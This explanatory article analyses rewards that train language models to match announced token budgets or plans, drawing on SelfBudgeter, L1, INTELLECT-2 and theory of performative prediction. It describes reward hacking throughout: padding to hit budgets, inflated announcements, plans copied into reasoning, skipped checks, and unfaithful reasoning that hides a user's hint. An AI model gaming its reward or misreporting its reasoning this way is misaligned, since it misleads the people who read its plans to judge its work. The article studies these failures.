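# Language models that announce a plan or budget and are rewarded for matching it

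## What it means for a model to announce a plan and be held to it

Some language models state how they will work before they begin, by giving a list of steps, a limit on length or a prediction of their own behaviour. Researchers have trained several such models with a reward for matching what they announced, hoping to make their work shorter, more focused on the topic and easier for a person to follow. The same reward could also produce less useful reasoning text, written only to agree with the opening statement, which matters to anyone who reads the plan to judge the work.

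A model given a maths problem might write "800" in a budget field, meaning that it will answer in 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and then write a 790-token solution. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models to work this way. It scored each response on whether the answer was right and how close its length was to the budget. The length part of the score fell to its minimum if the response was more than a set percentage over or under budget.

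An announced plan can also be a list of sub-questions. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that require looking up several facts. The model first lists its sub-questions in order, then reasons, searches and summarises for each in turn. During training, software measured how much the wording of the reasoning at each step overlapped with the sub-question planned for that step. The overlap could raise the score of a response whose answer had earned nothing.

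The budget or the list is the *announcement*. Everything the model produces after it (reasoning, actions, answer) is the *execution*. A *matching reward* is a training reward that rises as the execution comes closer to the announcement.

### How an announcement enters the work

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. So once "800" stands in the budget field, it is part of the input for every token after it, just as the user's question is. For a question *q*, an announcement *a* and an execution *e*, the probability of the whole output splits in two:

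P(a, e | q) = P(a | q) × P(e | q, a)

P(a | q) describes what the model tends to announce, and P(e | q, a) describes what it tends to do after announcing it. Training can change either distribution, so the match may improve because the model works differently or only because it announces different things.

Text in a model's input can have little influence on what the model does. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, put token budgets into the prompts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and told it to take them very seriously. On competition maths problems, the model wrote about 8,000 tokens of reasoning whether the budget was 1,000 or 32,000. A plan's influence may also fade over a long task. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied programming agents, which are models that read files, run commands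 and edit code over many steps. Developers usually put a plan in the agent's standing instructions, but the paper calls that plan "only advisory and without enforcement". The model picks each action from its current context, which fills with error messages and file contents as the task goes on.

After announcing a plan, many models write a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. It began as a prompting technique, when researchers found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way. The model writes several responses to one question, software scores each of them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens of the better responses become more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. Li and colleagues, Qian and colleagues and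 Marjanović and colleagues all use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response's score with the average for its group.

Suppose four responses to one problem all announce 800 tokens and reach the right answer, but run to 780, 820, 1,500 and 2,400 tokens. A reward for correctness alone gives them equal scores, so none beats the group average and the model learns nothing from them. If a reward for matching the announced length is added, the 780- and 820-token responses score higher than the other two. Training then makes all the text in those two responses more likely, including the key step in the algebra, the remark about being on budget and the second recheck of the sum. The score applies to the whole response and doesn't distinguish the sentences that solved the problem from those that only added length.

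### Guidance, forecast and fit

Suppose the 790-token solution consists of 500 tokens of algebra, which reach the right answer, and 290 tokens of checking.

The announcement may have guided the work. With 800 in its input, the model used a short algebraic method and skipped a second method that it would have tried with 3,000.

The announcement may instead have been a forecast. In that case, the model uses about 800 tokens on problems of this kind whatever number is in the field, training has taught it to predict that length, and the number has no effect on the solution.

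The model may instead have adjusted its work to fit the announced length. In that case, the algebra ended at token 500, but a response of that length would have scored badly, and training had made the model likely to continue with text resembling a check until it reached the announced length. A model can also skip a check it needs because it is running out of budget.

Each of these accounts is compatible with the same 790 tokens, word for word. They differ in what the model would have written with another number in the field. Changing the number and running the model again tests this. The solution will stay much the same if the announcement was only a forecast, and will change if the announcement guided or bent the work. Telling guided work from bent work takes a further test of whether the answer depends on the text that changed, and whether the answer got better or worse as a result. One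 output can also mix them, since a budget might guide the algebra and also make the model pad the end.

Lists of steps have the same problem. An agent may search in the planned order because of the plan, or because any sensible search would have gone in that order. It may also just echo the plan. Qian and colleagues compared each planned sub-question with the reasoning text at that step, not with the search query, so a model could repeat the sub-question's words and then search for something else. With an earlier form of their reward, the model copied the plan into its reasoning verbatim, which is at least visible in the text.

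### Filler, post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

People use these terms loosely for any reasoning text they distrust, but they name different things.

*Filler* is reasoning text that someone could remove or alter without changing the answer or action. Marjanović and colleagues give a likely example from a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which they had trained with a reward for coming within 100 tokens of a budget in the prompt. The model was asked to combine 73, 91 and 36 into an equation equal to 18, using about 300 tokens. It found (36 + 73) − 91 on its third attempt, then worked out the same sum three more times, remarking along the way that it was still within 300 tokens. The repeats are filler if removing them would leave the answer unchanged. They were also poor checks, because the model never went back to its first attempt, (73 − 91) + 36,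 which also equals 18 but which it had miscalculated as 28.

Marjanović and colleagues take the remark about the budget as a sign that the model is aware of its token use. Training could also have made the remark common because it tended to appear in responses of the right length. Repetition alone does not show which explanation is right, since DeepSeek-R1 also repeats earlier reasoning, sometimes word for word, and its training neither rewarded nor penalised keeping to a budget. Marjanović and colleagues call this repetition rumination.

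*Post-hoc reasoning* is text that a model writes after its answer is already settled, but that reads as if it led to the answer. Suppose a model is asked which of four cities is a country's capital, and its internal state fixes the answer before it writes anything. If it then writes a paragraph that weighs all four cities and arrives at the right one, the weighing had no effect on the answer.

Reasoning is *unfaithful* when it does not reflect what determined the output. For example, a model might answer A to a question but switch to C when the user mentions that a professor favours C, then write a technical justification that doesn't mention the professor. The justification may still influence the answer, since removing it might make the model go back to A. Marjanović and colleagues noticed some DeepSeek-R1 answers that did not follow from the reasoning before them, but they say stronger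 claims about faithfulness need deeper investigation.

What a model writes after settling on an answer can still be honest. A model that writes that it has found 18 and will now check it describes the order of events accurately, even if the check changes nothing. The check is filler on this problem, but the same habit would catch a mistake on another. It would be post-hoc reasoning only if the text presented the check as how the model found the answer.

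### Who supplies the announcement, and what enforces it

An announcement that appears in a model's output may not have come from the model. In Li and colleagues' system, three parties can fill in the budget field. On an ordinary question, the model picks the number. When a user wants a limit, the software enters the user's number and the model continues from there. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues showed the model 3,630 worked examples in which they had filled in the field with the measured length of an existing response. DeepSeek-R1, rather than the model in training, wrote 630 of these responses.

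In those examples, the number appears before the work but was added after the work was finished, so it is always exactly right. The examples can teach a model to forecast, but none of them shows a number influencing the work. A reader who has only the transcript can't see this difference, because the field looks the same no matter who chose the number.

A limit set in the prompt differs from an announced one because the model can comply without having stated anything. Marjanović and colleagues gave their models budgets of this kind, and Liu and colleagues studied plans that were likewise set out in standing instructions. Such experiments show whether models follow instructions about plans and budgets, but their evidence applies only by analogy to announcements that models choose themselves.

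How an announced plan is enforced varies as much as who writes it. A reward acts during training and leaves the model with a habit, while software can act as the model works. *BudgetThinker* (2025) combines a length reward in training with software that inserts markers into the model's output to show that seven eighths of the budget remain, then six eighths, and so on. At the limit, the software cuts off the reasoning, adds a heading for the final answer and allows another 50 tokens. When a response ends on budget under such a cut-off, the match may show only that the software works. Often nothing enforces the announcement, as when DeepSeek-R1 is given a budget in its prompt.

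Rewarding a model for matching its announced plan is different from rewarding it for making a good plan. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) describes a model that learns to break a question into sub-questions, and the reward for the plan depends on how closely those sub-questions correspond to a human annotator's breakdown. That score doesn't depend on what the model does after planning, so a model could earn full marks for its plan and then ignore it.

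### Plans in deployed products

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT begins its reply to longer and more complex requests with an outline of its work, and the user can add instructions or change its direction while it is still working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, for the later GPT-5.5, still lists such preambles as important in work that relies heavily on tools. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, which covers an earlier OpenAI guide, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to sketch a plan at the start and then give short progress updates. Training a model to produce plans is different from rewarding it for keeping to them.

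Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode with a stricter barrier between planning and editing. Claude reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that edits to the source code stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has allowed permissions to be bypassed. The sample plan in Anthropic's *Plan mode*, a course page, lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks and the tests that will verify the result. Users can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before Claude proceeds, so the final plan may be partly the user's work.

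Once the user approves the plan, Claude starts editing under whichever permission setting the user chose. In one of these settings, auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic says this model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unrecognised infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile content, but doesn't mention it comparing the edits with the approved plan.

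Neither OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 nor Anthropic's account of permission modes mentions a training reward for matching what the model announced. This is weak evidence about what the companies do, since product pages seldom describe training rewards. The explicit descriptions of such rewards come from research papers, some with industry authors. Qian and colleagues include researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and Li and colleagues list affiliations with ByteDance and Peking University. The models in those two papers have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

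## What a reward for matching the announcement teaches, in theory

Researchers usually add a matching reward to a reward for getting the answer right. In its simplest form, the total for one response is

R = C + λM

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. M measures how closely the execution matches the announcement, from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the researchers choose. For a token budget, M might follow a bell curve:

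M = exp(−(L − a)² / 2w²)

Here *a* is the announced number of tokens, *L* is the number the model writes, and *w* is the width of the curve. *M* is 1 when *a* and *L* are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Actual systems use other curves and combine the terms in other ways, and some of those choices matter a great deal.

### Three ways to a better match

Suppose a problem takes the model 600 tokens when no budget influences it. After announcing *a*, the model writes 600 + s(a − 600) tokens on average. The number *s* is the strength of the announcement's pull on the length. At s = 0 the announcement has no effect, and at s = 1 the model lands on whatever number it announced. The average gap between announcement and execution is then

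a − [600 + s(a − 600)] = (1 − s)(a − 600)

Training can shrink this product by moving *a* towards 600, so that the model forecasts its own work better. It can also move *s* towards 1, so that the model changes its work to match the announced number by trimming, padding or picking another method.

Lengths also vary from one attempt to the next, which opens another way to raise the score. If they scatter around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected match is

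w/√(w² + σ²) × exp(−gap² / 2(w² + σ²))

Even with no gap, the first factor limits the score. At a width of 100, a model whose lengths scatter by 300 tokens averages 0.32, and one whose lengths scatter by 50 averages 0.89. So a model scores higher by announcing work whose length it can match reliably, such as one standard method written out in full, even where a more open search would suit the problem better. When the announcement is a list of steps, a vague list such as "Analyse the problem, then solve it" is the easy choice because it matches almost any solution.

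Managers with bonus targets behave similarly. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) argued that they try to set targets they can easily reach, and then do their best to reach them even if it damages the company. In one case, a maker of heavy equipment shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time. Workers then finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer, at great extra cost.

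### Why training does not choose among them

GRPO belongs to a family of training methods called policy gradients. For a question *q*, an announcement *a* and an execution *e*, these methods change the model's parameters along the average of

(R − b) × [∇ log P(a | q) + ∇ log P(e | q, a)]

Here *b* is a baseline, which in GRPO is the group's average score, and each ∇ log P is the direction of change that makes that piece of text more likely. The same multiplier, R − b, applies to the announcement and the execution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that in GRPO and the older method REINFORCE it also applies to every token within them.

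Suppose one response announces 600 tokens and stops at 610. Another announces 1,000, solves the problem in 600 and pads to 990. Both answers are correct and both lengths are within 10 tokens of the announcement, so at a width of 100 both earn 1 + 0.995λ. The reward therefore favours accurate forecasting and padding equally. Which one the model learns depends on other factors, such as how often it produced each kind of response at the start of training.

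Some methods assign credit more finely. VinePPO, which is covered in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), samples several continuations from a point partway through a response and averages their rewards to estimate the value of that point. This could separate the padding from the algebra, but it would still credit the padding, because once the model has written 1,000 in the budget field, continuations that run to 1,000 tokens earn more than those that stop at 600.

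A small λ is not a sure protection either, because GRPO in its usual form also divides R − b by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, their scores differ only in λM, so λ cancels out and training favours responses solely by how well they match the announcement.

### What 400 tokens of padding earn

Once a response has announced 1,000 tokens, only the execution can still change. Suppose again that the problem needs 600 tokens and the bell curve has a width of 100. The table gives the match at each length, for the two-sided curve and for a version that penalises only overruns.

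| Tokens written | Two-sided match | Overrun-only match |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| 700 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 800 | 0.135 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.607 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,100 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

Under the two-sided curve, a response that stops at 600 tokens is four widths short of the announced 1,000, so M is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. Padding the response to 1,000 tokens raises M to 1. With λ at 0.5, the 400 tokens of padding raise the reward for a right answer from 1.0002 to 1.5.

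Most of the gain comes from the last 200 tokens. The first 50 add only 0.001 to the reward, so a model whose lengths vary little around 600 may never write answers long enough to get the larger gain. With a width of 300, padding to 1,000 adds 0.29 in total instead of 0.5, but the first 50 tokens add 0.05. A more lenient curve therefore rewards padding less but makes it easier to learn in training.

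Penalizing only overruns removes the reward for padding, but the model can still add 400 useless tokens without being penalized. It also encourages inflated announcements. A model that announces 5,000 tokens for every problem will almost never overrun, and its users will learn little from the number.

Both curves can also reward the model for stopping useful work early. Suppose the model announced 1,000 tokens but needs 1,400, and the last 400 are for a check that raises the chance of a right answer from 90 to 95 per cent. Skipping the check lowers expected correctness by 0.05 but raises the match score by almost 0.5.

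A penalty on every token would discourage padding, but it would have to be large. With the two-sided curve and λ at 0.5, it would need to be about 0.0013 per token. A correct, unpadded 600-token solution would then lose nearly 0.8 of the reward of 1 for correctness.

A bonus formula that the Soviet Union introduced in 1971 handles the problem better. Each enterprise chose its own output target and earned a bonus at rate β for every unit it added to the target. It earned a bonus at a lower rate, α, for each unit produced above the target, and lost a bonus at a higher rate, γ, for each unit it fell short. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman showed that the enterprise's best target is the one it will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). If α, β and γ are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, that probability is one half, so the enterprise does best by announcing its median forecast.

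Weitzman noted that the formula also works for costs, where less is better, so it can be applied to tokens. Suppose a model starts with a budget of 1,000 tokens and earns 1 point for every thousand tokens by which its announcement is below that budget. It then earns 0.7 points per thousand tokens it uses below its announcement, or loses 1.3 per thousand above it. On the 600-token problem, the honest forecast of 600 earns the most, 0.40 points. Announcing 400 and overrunning earns 0.34, announcing 1,000 and stopping at 600 earns 0.28, and announcing 1,000 and padding to that length earns nothing. The formula would still reward skipping a useful check unless the reward for correctness outweighed the points gained by skipping it.

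### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An announcement that influences the execution is a *performative* prediction, meaning one that affects its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. People's predictions about their own behaviour can also influence it, even without a reward. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reviews evidence that asking people to predict whether they will do something often makes them more likely to do it.

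For such predictions, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ideas that coincide in ordinary forecasting. A forecast is *stable* if it is the best forecast of the outcomes it brings about. It is a *fixed point*, meaning that someone who saw those outcomes and forecast again would give the same forecast. A forecast is *optimal* if it has the smallest error of all possible forecasts when each is scored against the outcomes it would bring about.

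Their example of a biased coin shows how a stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest error. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because it makes the chance exactly 75 per cent. A forecast of 83 per cent makes the chance only 77 per cent, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

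Some situations have no stable forecast. If the outcome is 0 after any forecast of one half or more and 1 after any lower forecast, repeated retraining alternates between forecasting 0 and forecasting 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable point if the outcome responds weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error is smooth and strongly curved. On the 600-token problem with *s* at 0.5, a model that announces 1,000 tokens writes 800. If it then announces 800, it writes 700, and the numbers approach 600. Because this procedure adjusts the announcement and not *s*, it arrives at an honest forecast.

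When the reward also counts an announcement's effect on the outcome, the highest-scoring announcement can differ from what happens. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters most for reporting the probabilities they believe. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that such rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied an expert whose report affects the event it describes. They proved that, for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where a unique fixed point (a report that matches the probabilities it brings about) exists but another report scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to reports, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. In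 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring reports were a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities on average.

Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if published. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points, meaning that publishing any of them would make the probability of a run match the forecast. Under the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, the AI's expected score is 0.82 for a forecast of 10 or 90 per cent and 0.52 for 60. The score therefore favours the two more certain forecasts, but it is the same whether the bank will probably be safe or will probably collapse.

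The result also depends on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that updates which adjust the prediction while holding the outcome fixed tend towards fixed points, but not necessarily the one that scores best. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also account for the prediction's effect on the outcome, so they favour the predictions that score highest. The expert in this theory influences the outcome only through its report, whereas a language model writes the outcome itself, so training can also change how strongly it follows its announcements. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), even fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour, to make it predict itself, changed that behaviour.

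These results describe which behaviour a reward favours, but a particular training run may never reach that behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning may not converge at all.

### Accurate and uninformative

At s = 1, every announcement is a fixed point. A model that announces 1,000 tokens writes 1,000, but it would have written 400 or 3,000 if it had announced those instead. The match is perfect even if the number is unrelated to the problem's difficulty. An announcement is informative only if it varies with what the problems require, which M does not measure.

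*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues generally that several values would usually each still hold after being announced, and that a scored predictor can pick whichever suits it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case, in the setting of Perdomo and colleagues, where a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) discusses a simple version of this problem in robotics, in which a robot chooses movements to minimise its own prediction error. Such a robot may specialise in predicting what happens when it stays still. A language model rewarded only for the match could similarly announce and follow one short, fixed routine for every question. The correctness term lowers the reward for this when the routine gives wrong answers, but not when the routine is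 a right answer followed by padding.

### When filler pays

Adding text pays when the gain in λM exceeds the expected loss in correctness plus any charge for length. Filler leaves the answer unchanged, so without a charge for length any gain in M is enough. Four features of a reward make that gain available or increase its influence:

- The target is two-sided. A response that finishes early then scores below one that runs on to the announced length.
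- The match depends on surface text, such as length or shared words. A repeated sum adds as many tokens as a new one, and copying a planned sub-question raises the word overlap. If software instead checked whether an agent had run the test it planned, text alone could not raise M, though the agent might still run an empty test.
- The model cannot revise its announcement. If it could change 1,000 to 600 on finding the problem easy, it would have no reason to pad. Free revision at the very end would make the match worthless, because the model could simply report the length it had reached. A small charge avoids this. With λ at 0.5 and a charge of 0.1, revising to the right number pays only if M would otherwise fall below 0.8.
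- The match earns a reward even when the answer is wrong. On problems the model almost never solves, λM is then nearly all it can earn. Multiplying the terms, as in R = C(1 + λM), removes this incentive. It doesn't remove the incentive to pad after a right answer, which still gains almost the whole of λ.

### The case for commitment

The pressure to match the announcement, which can lead to padding, can also improve the work. Suppose the model habitually rechecks its sums and writes 1,500 tokens where 600 would do. If it announces 600 and training rewards it for stopping there, it may lose only the rechecks. Because the model sets the number after reading the problem, its effort can also match the difficulty, which a single limit for all problems cannot achieve. This requires something else in the reward to favour announcing 600 over 1,500, since M can be 1 for both.

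Commitment could also help with long tasks, where a plan's influence may fade as the context fills with other text. Rewarding the model for matching its plan in late steps would train it to keep using the plan. Predictability is also useful in itself. Weitzman showed that when extra effort can raise output, the Soviet bonus formula brings results closer to the announced target, which lets planners rely on that target. A user who pays by the token might value an announced budget for the same reason.

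How much a model gains from following a plan depends on the plan. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested LLaDA, a model that fills in many words in parallel instead of writing from left to right, with plans written in advance. On a set of school maths problems, LLaDA got 75.6 per cent right without a plan, and a 25-token plan added 3.9 percentage points. Plans that LLaDA wrote for itself lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points. Plans from weak models hurt on every benchmark, which the paper attributes to partial plans constraining the search without giving it enough structure. The experiment did not reward LLaDA for matching the plan, but the results suggest that teaching a model to follow its own poor plans more closely would make its answers worse.

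Designers of planning software have long faced the same trade-off. An agent that never reconsiders its plan keeps following it after the situation has changed, while one that reconsiders at every step wastes effort deliberating.

### Predictions that experiments can test

A rising match score does not reveal which of these changes produced it, but each would leave different traces:

- Researchers can measure *s* before and after training by changing the announced number and rerunning the model. It will rise only if training taught the model to fit its work to the number.
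- They can compare the announcements with the lengths the model writes when it has no budget. Better forecasts will rise and fall with those lengths from problem to problem. If the model has learned to choose easy announcements, they will cluster around a few numbers, or its plans will become vaguer.
- They can train one model with a two-sided target and another with a penalty only for overrunning. The first should write more removable text when it has announced too much. The second should announce larger budgets as training goes on and leave more of them unused.
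- They can let the model revise its announcement for a small charge, which should reduce padding on problems that prove easier than expected. Paying for the match only when the answer is right should make the most difference on problems the model rarely solves.
- If commitment improves the work, a model trained with a matching reward should get more answers right than one trained without it, at the same average number of tokens.

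## Training experiments with token budgets

A token budget in a prompt has some effect on how much a model writes, even if the model wasn't trained to follow budgets. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model with 8 billion parameters used 433 tokens of reasoning when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Raising the budget by 768 tokens therefore added 302 tokens, so *s*, the change in length per extra token of budget, was about 0.4. Accuracy did not measurably change across the budgets.

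Several groups have since used rewards to train models to match their token budgets more closely. In most of their experiments the budget came from the prompt, and in a few the model wrote it as part of its output.

### Budgets from the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems that each ended with an instruction to think for *n* tokens. They drew *n* at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for a response of length *L* was

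R = C − 0.0003 × |n − L|

where C is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike a bell curve, this formula rewards the first token of padding as much as the last. The length term can even outweigh correctness. If the prompt asks for 3,600 tokens, a right answer of 200 tokens scores −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly 3,600. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model towards the target even when fewer tokens would do.

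After 700 training steps, the average length on maths tests was within about 3 per cent of the requested length. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18 per cent. On tests unlike the training problems, average lengths missed the target by 21 per cent for general reasoning and 41 per cent for general knowledge. The misses were largest when the prompt asked for long reasoning about knowledge questions, which seldom need it, so the training to fill the budget carried over only partly. Another 500 steps of training cut the root-mean-square error on maths to 10 per cent but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suspect that accuracy fell because the stricter model was less able to write more on hard problems.

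A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested number of tokens as a ceiling. A right answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more (up to 1), and a wrong one earns nothing. In one comparison on four maths tests, L1-Max got 46.2 per cent right with an average of 720 tokens, while the exact-length version got 41.2 per cent with 758. The ceiling let the model write little on easy problems and more on hard ones. This fits the prediction that penalising both overruns and underruns produces more removable text than penalising overruns alone. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ceiling, because L1-Max started from the exact-length model, trained for a further 120 steps and earned a direct bonus for brevity.

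A model rewarded for matching a token budget does not necessarily learn to follow it. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same formula, with the same weight of 0.0003, to a model with 32 billion parameters. They simplified the task by choosing targets from a short list, from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one run and from 2,000 to 10,000 in the other. Scores on maths and coding problems rose, but the length penalty shrank much more slowly than in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the model had not learned to keep to its budget by the end of the runs. Jaghouar and colleagues leave open whether a heavier weight on length would have helped.

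Following a budget can also reduce accuracy. In the experiment that produced the sum repeated three times, Marjanović and colleagues trained a small model to stay within a budget, and its accuracy fell. They suggest that keeping track of length places an extra load on the model, even when it doesn't mention length in its reasoning. The reward may also have made the model stop before it had finished useful work.

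### How SelfBudgeter scores a response

Li and colleagues had the model write the budget itself. In SelfBudgeter, reinforcement learning begins after the model has studied worked examples with the budget field filled in. For each problem the model writes five responses, and software scores each one in three steps:

- A response in the wrong format gets −1, and the scoring stops there.
- A right answer gets between 0.5 and 1 and a wrong answer between −0.5 and 0, depending on how well the length matches the budget.
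- The response loses 0.4 if its budget is larger than the number of tokens the original model took to solve the same problem. If the original model got the problem wrong, any budget is free of this charge.

A right answer scores at least 0.1, and a wrong answer scores at most 0. Unlike in L1, a wrong answer can therefore never outscore a right one through a good match.

The second step depends on a tolerance, α. If the length *L* differs from the announced budget *a* by more than the fraction α of *a*, the response gets the minimum for its category. Within that range its score is

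minimum + (maximum − minimum) × ½ [1 + cos(π |L − L\*| / 2αa)]

Here L\* is the length that scores best. For a right answer it is (1 − α)a, the shortest length permitted, and for a wrong answer it is (1 + α)a, the longest. Li and colleagues wanted right answers to be brief and wrong ones to show more effort.

Now fix the length of a right answer and ask which announcement would have earned the most. The score peaks when L = (1 − α)a, so the best announcement is

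a = L / (1 − α)

which is always larger than *L*. An honest announcement, with a = L, lies exactly halfway between the best and worst points of the range. It scores 0.75 whatever the tolerance. The table gives the score of a right answer of 600 tokens under two tolerances, leaving out the charge of 0.4.

| Budget announced | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
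| 600 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 700 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 750 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,300 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the loose tolerance, a model does best by announcing twice as many tokens as it will write, and with the tight one, by announcing a quarter more. The 0.4 penalty would outweigh the 0.25 gain from exaggerating, but it often doesn't apply. On GSM8K, the original model averaged 2,865 tokens and the trained one 1,232, so the trained model could announce double the length of a typical answer without incurring the penalty.

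The formula also keeps some of the incentive to pad. For example, if α is 0.5 and the model announces 1,600 tokens but solves the problem in 600, it earns 0.5 by stopping there and 1 by adding 200 tokens of any text that leaves the answer correct.

### Inflated budgets and collapsed ones

Li and colleagues observed this inflation when they fixed the tolerance at 0.5. The model first learned to match its budget to its output length. Later in training, it announced larger budgets while its output lengths moved towards the short end of the permitted range. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted.

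A tight tolerance caused a different problem. The budget quickly came to match the response length, so the model accurately predicted how much it would write anyway but did not learn to choose a good budget. With the tolerance fixed at 0.2, the model solved 10 per cent of the problems on the 2025 AIME, a hard American maths competition, using 1,546 tokens on average. The version that Li and colleagues finally adopted solved 21 per cent, using 4,288 tokens on average.

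That version lowers the tolerance α linearly from 6.0 to 0.1 during training, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate for most of the run but doesn't remove it. The formula for the best announcement holds only when α is below 1, roughly the last 15 per cent of the run. Before that, a larger budget always improves the score of a right answer, but early on the improvement is slight. At a tolerance of 6, an honest announcement scores 0.75 and an arbitrarily large one scores no more than about 0.81. The incentive grows as α falls towards 1, and at 0.9 the best announcement is ten times the length. Training passes through this stretch quickly, and by the end the best announcement is only 11 per cent above the length.

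### How well the budgets matched

The published match rates come from versions with a fixed tolerance. The best of these learned the format from GSM8K and similar examples and used a tolerance of 0.2. It came within 50 per cent of the announced budget on 97.65 per cent of GSM8K responses and 95.82 per cent of responses on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 65 per cent of responses came within 20 per cent. For versions that had started from DeepSeek-R1's much longer solutions, only 71 to 80 per cent of responses came within 50 per cent of the budget.

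With a tolerance of 0.5, a 600-token answer counts as matching a 1,200-token budget and is rewarded. A model can therefore have a high match rate even if its budgets are heavily inflated.

Reinforcement learning brought the model's response lengths closer to its announced budgets. Before this training, the best version came within 50 per cent of its budget on only 41 per cent of MATH problems. During the training, the model's average response length on MATH fell from 3,043 to 780 tokens, so it changed how it solved the problems as well as the budgets it announced.

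Li and colleagues then tested the number's influence by filling in the budget field themselves, with values from 50 to 2,000. Average length rose linearly with the budget, so the number affects the work and is not only a forecast. They describe the slope as moderate, and the line started higher for harder problems. A value of *s* between 0 and 1 would produce this pattern. When the model chose its own budgets, each extra token of budget was associated with 1.03 extra tokens of text on MATH problems and 0.79 on GSM8K. These slopes combine influence and forecasting, since harder problems lead to both larger budgets and longer answers. Running the same test before reinforcement learning would have shown whether the matching reward increased the budget's effect or the worked examples had already taught it.

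### What the match term added

Li and colleagues trained models with parts of the reward removed to separate the effects of each part. Each cell below gives accuracy and average length in tokens. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 73.1%, 2,865 | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
| Format and correctness | 84.6%, 1,258 | 76.3%, 3,123 | 20.0%, 11,095 |
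| The same plus the match term | 82.9%, 2,151 | 78.0%, 3,109 | 15.6%, 4,672 |
| The same plus the charge for large budgets | 84.3%, 1,263 | 76.7%, 2,983 | 21.1%, 7,263 |
| All parts | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |

On GSM8K, adding the match term alone lengthened answers by 71 per cent, from 1,258 to 2,151 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Longer answers are to be expected when a model is rewarded for matching its announced budget and nothing keeps that budget low. Adding the penalty for large budgets brought the length back down. Li and colleagues do not show that the extra 893 tokens were padding. The tokens could also be fuller working, in keeping with larger budgets.

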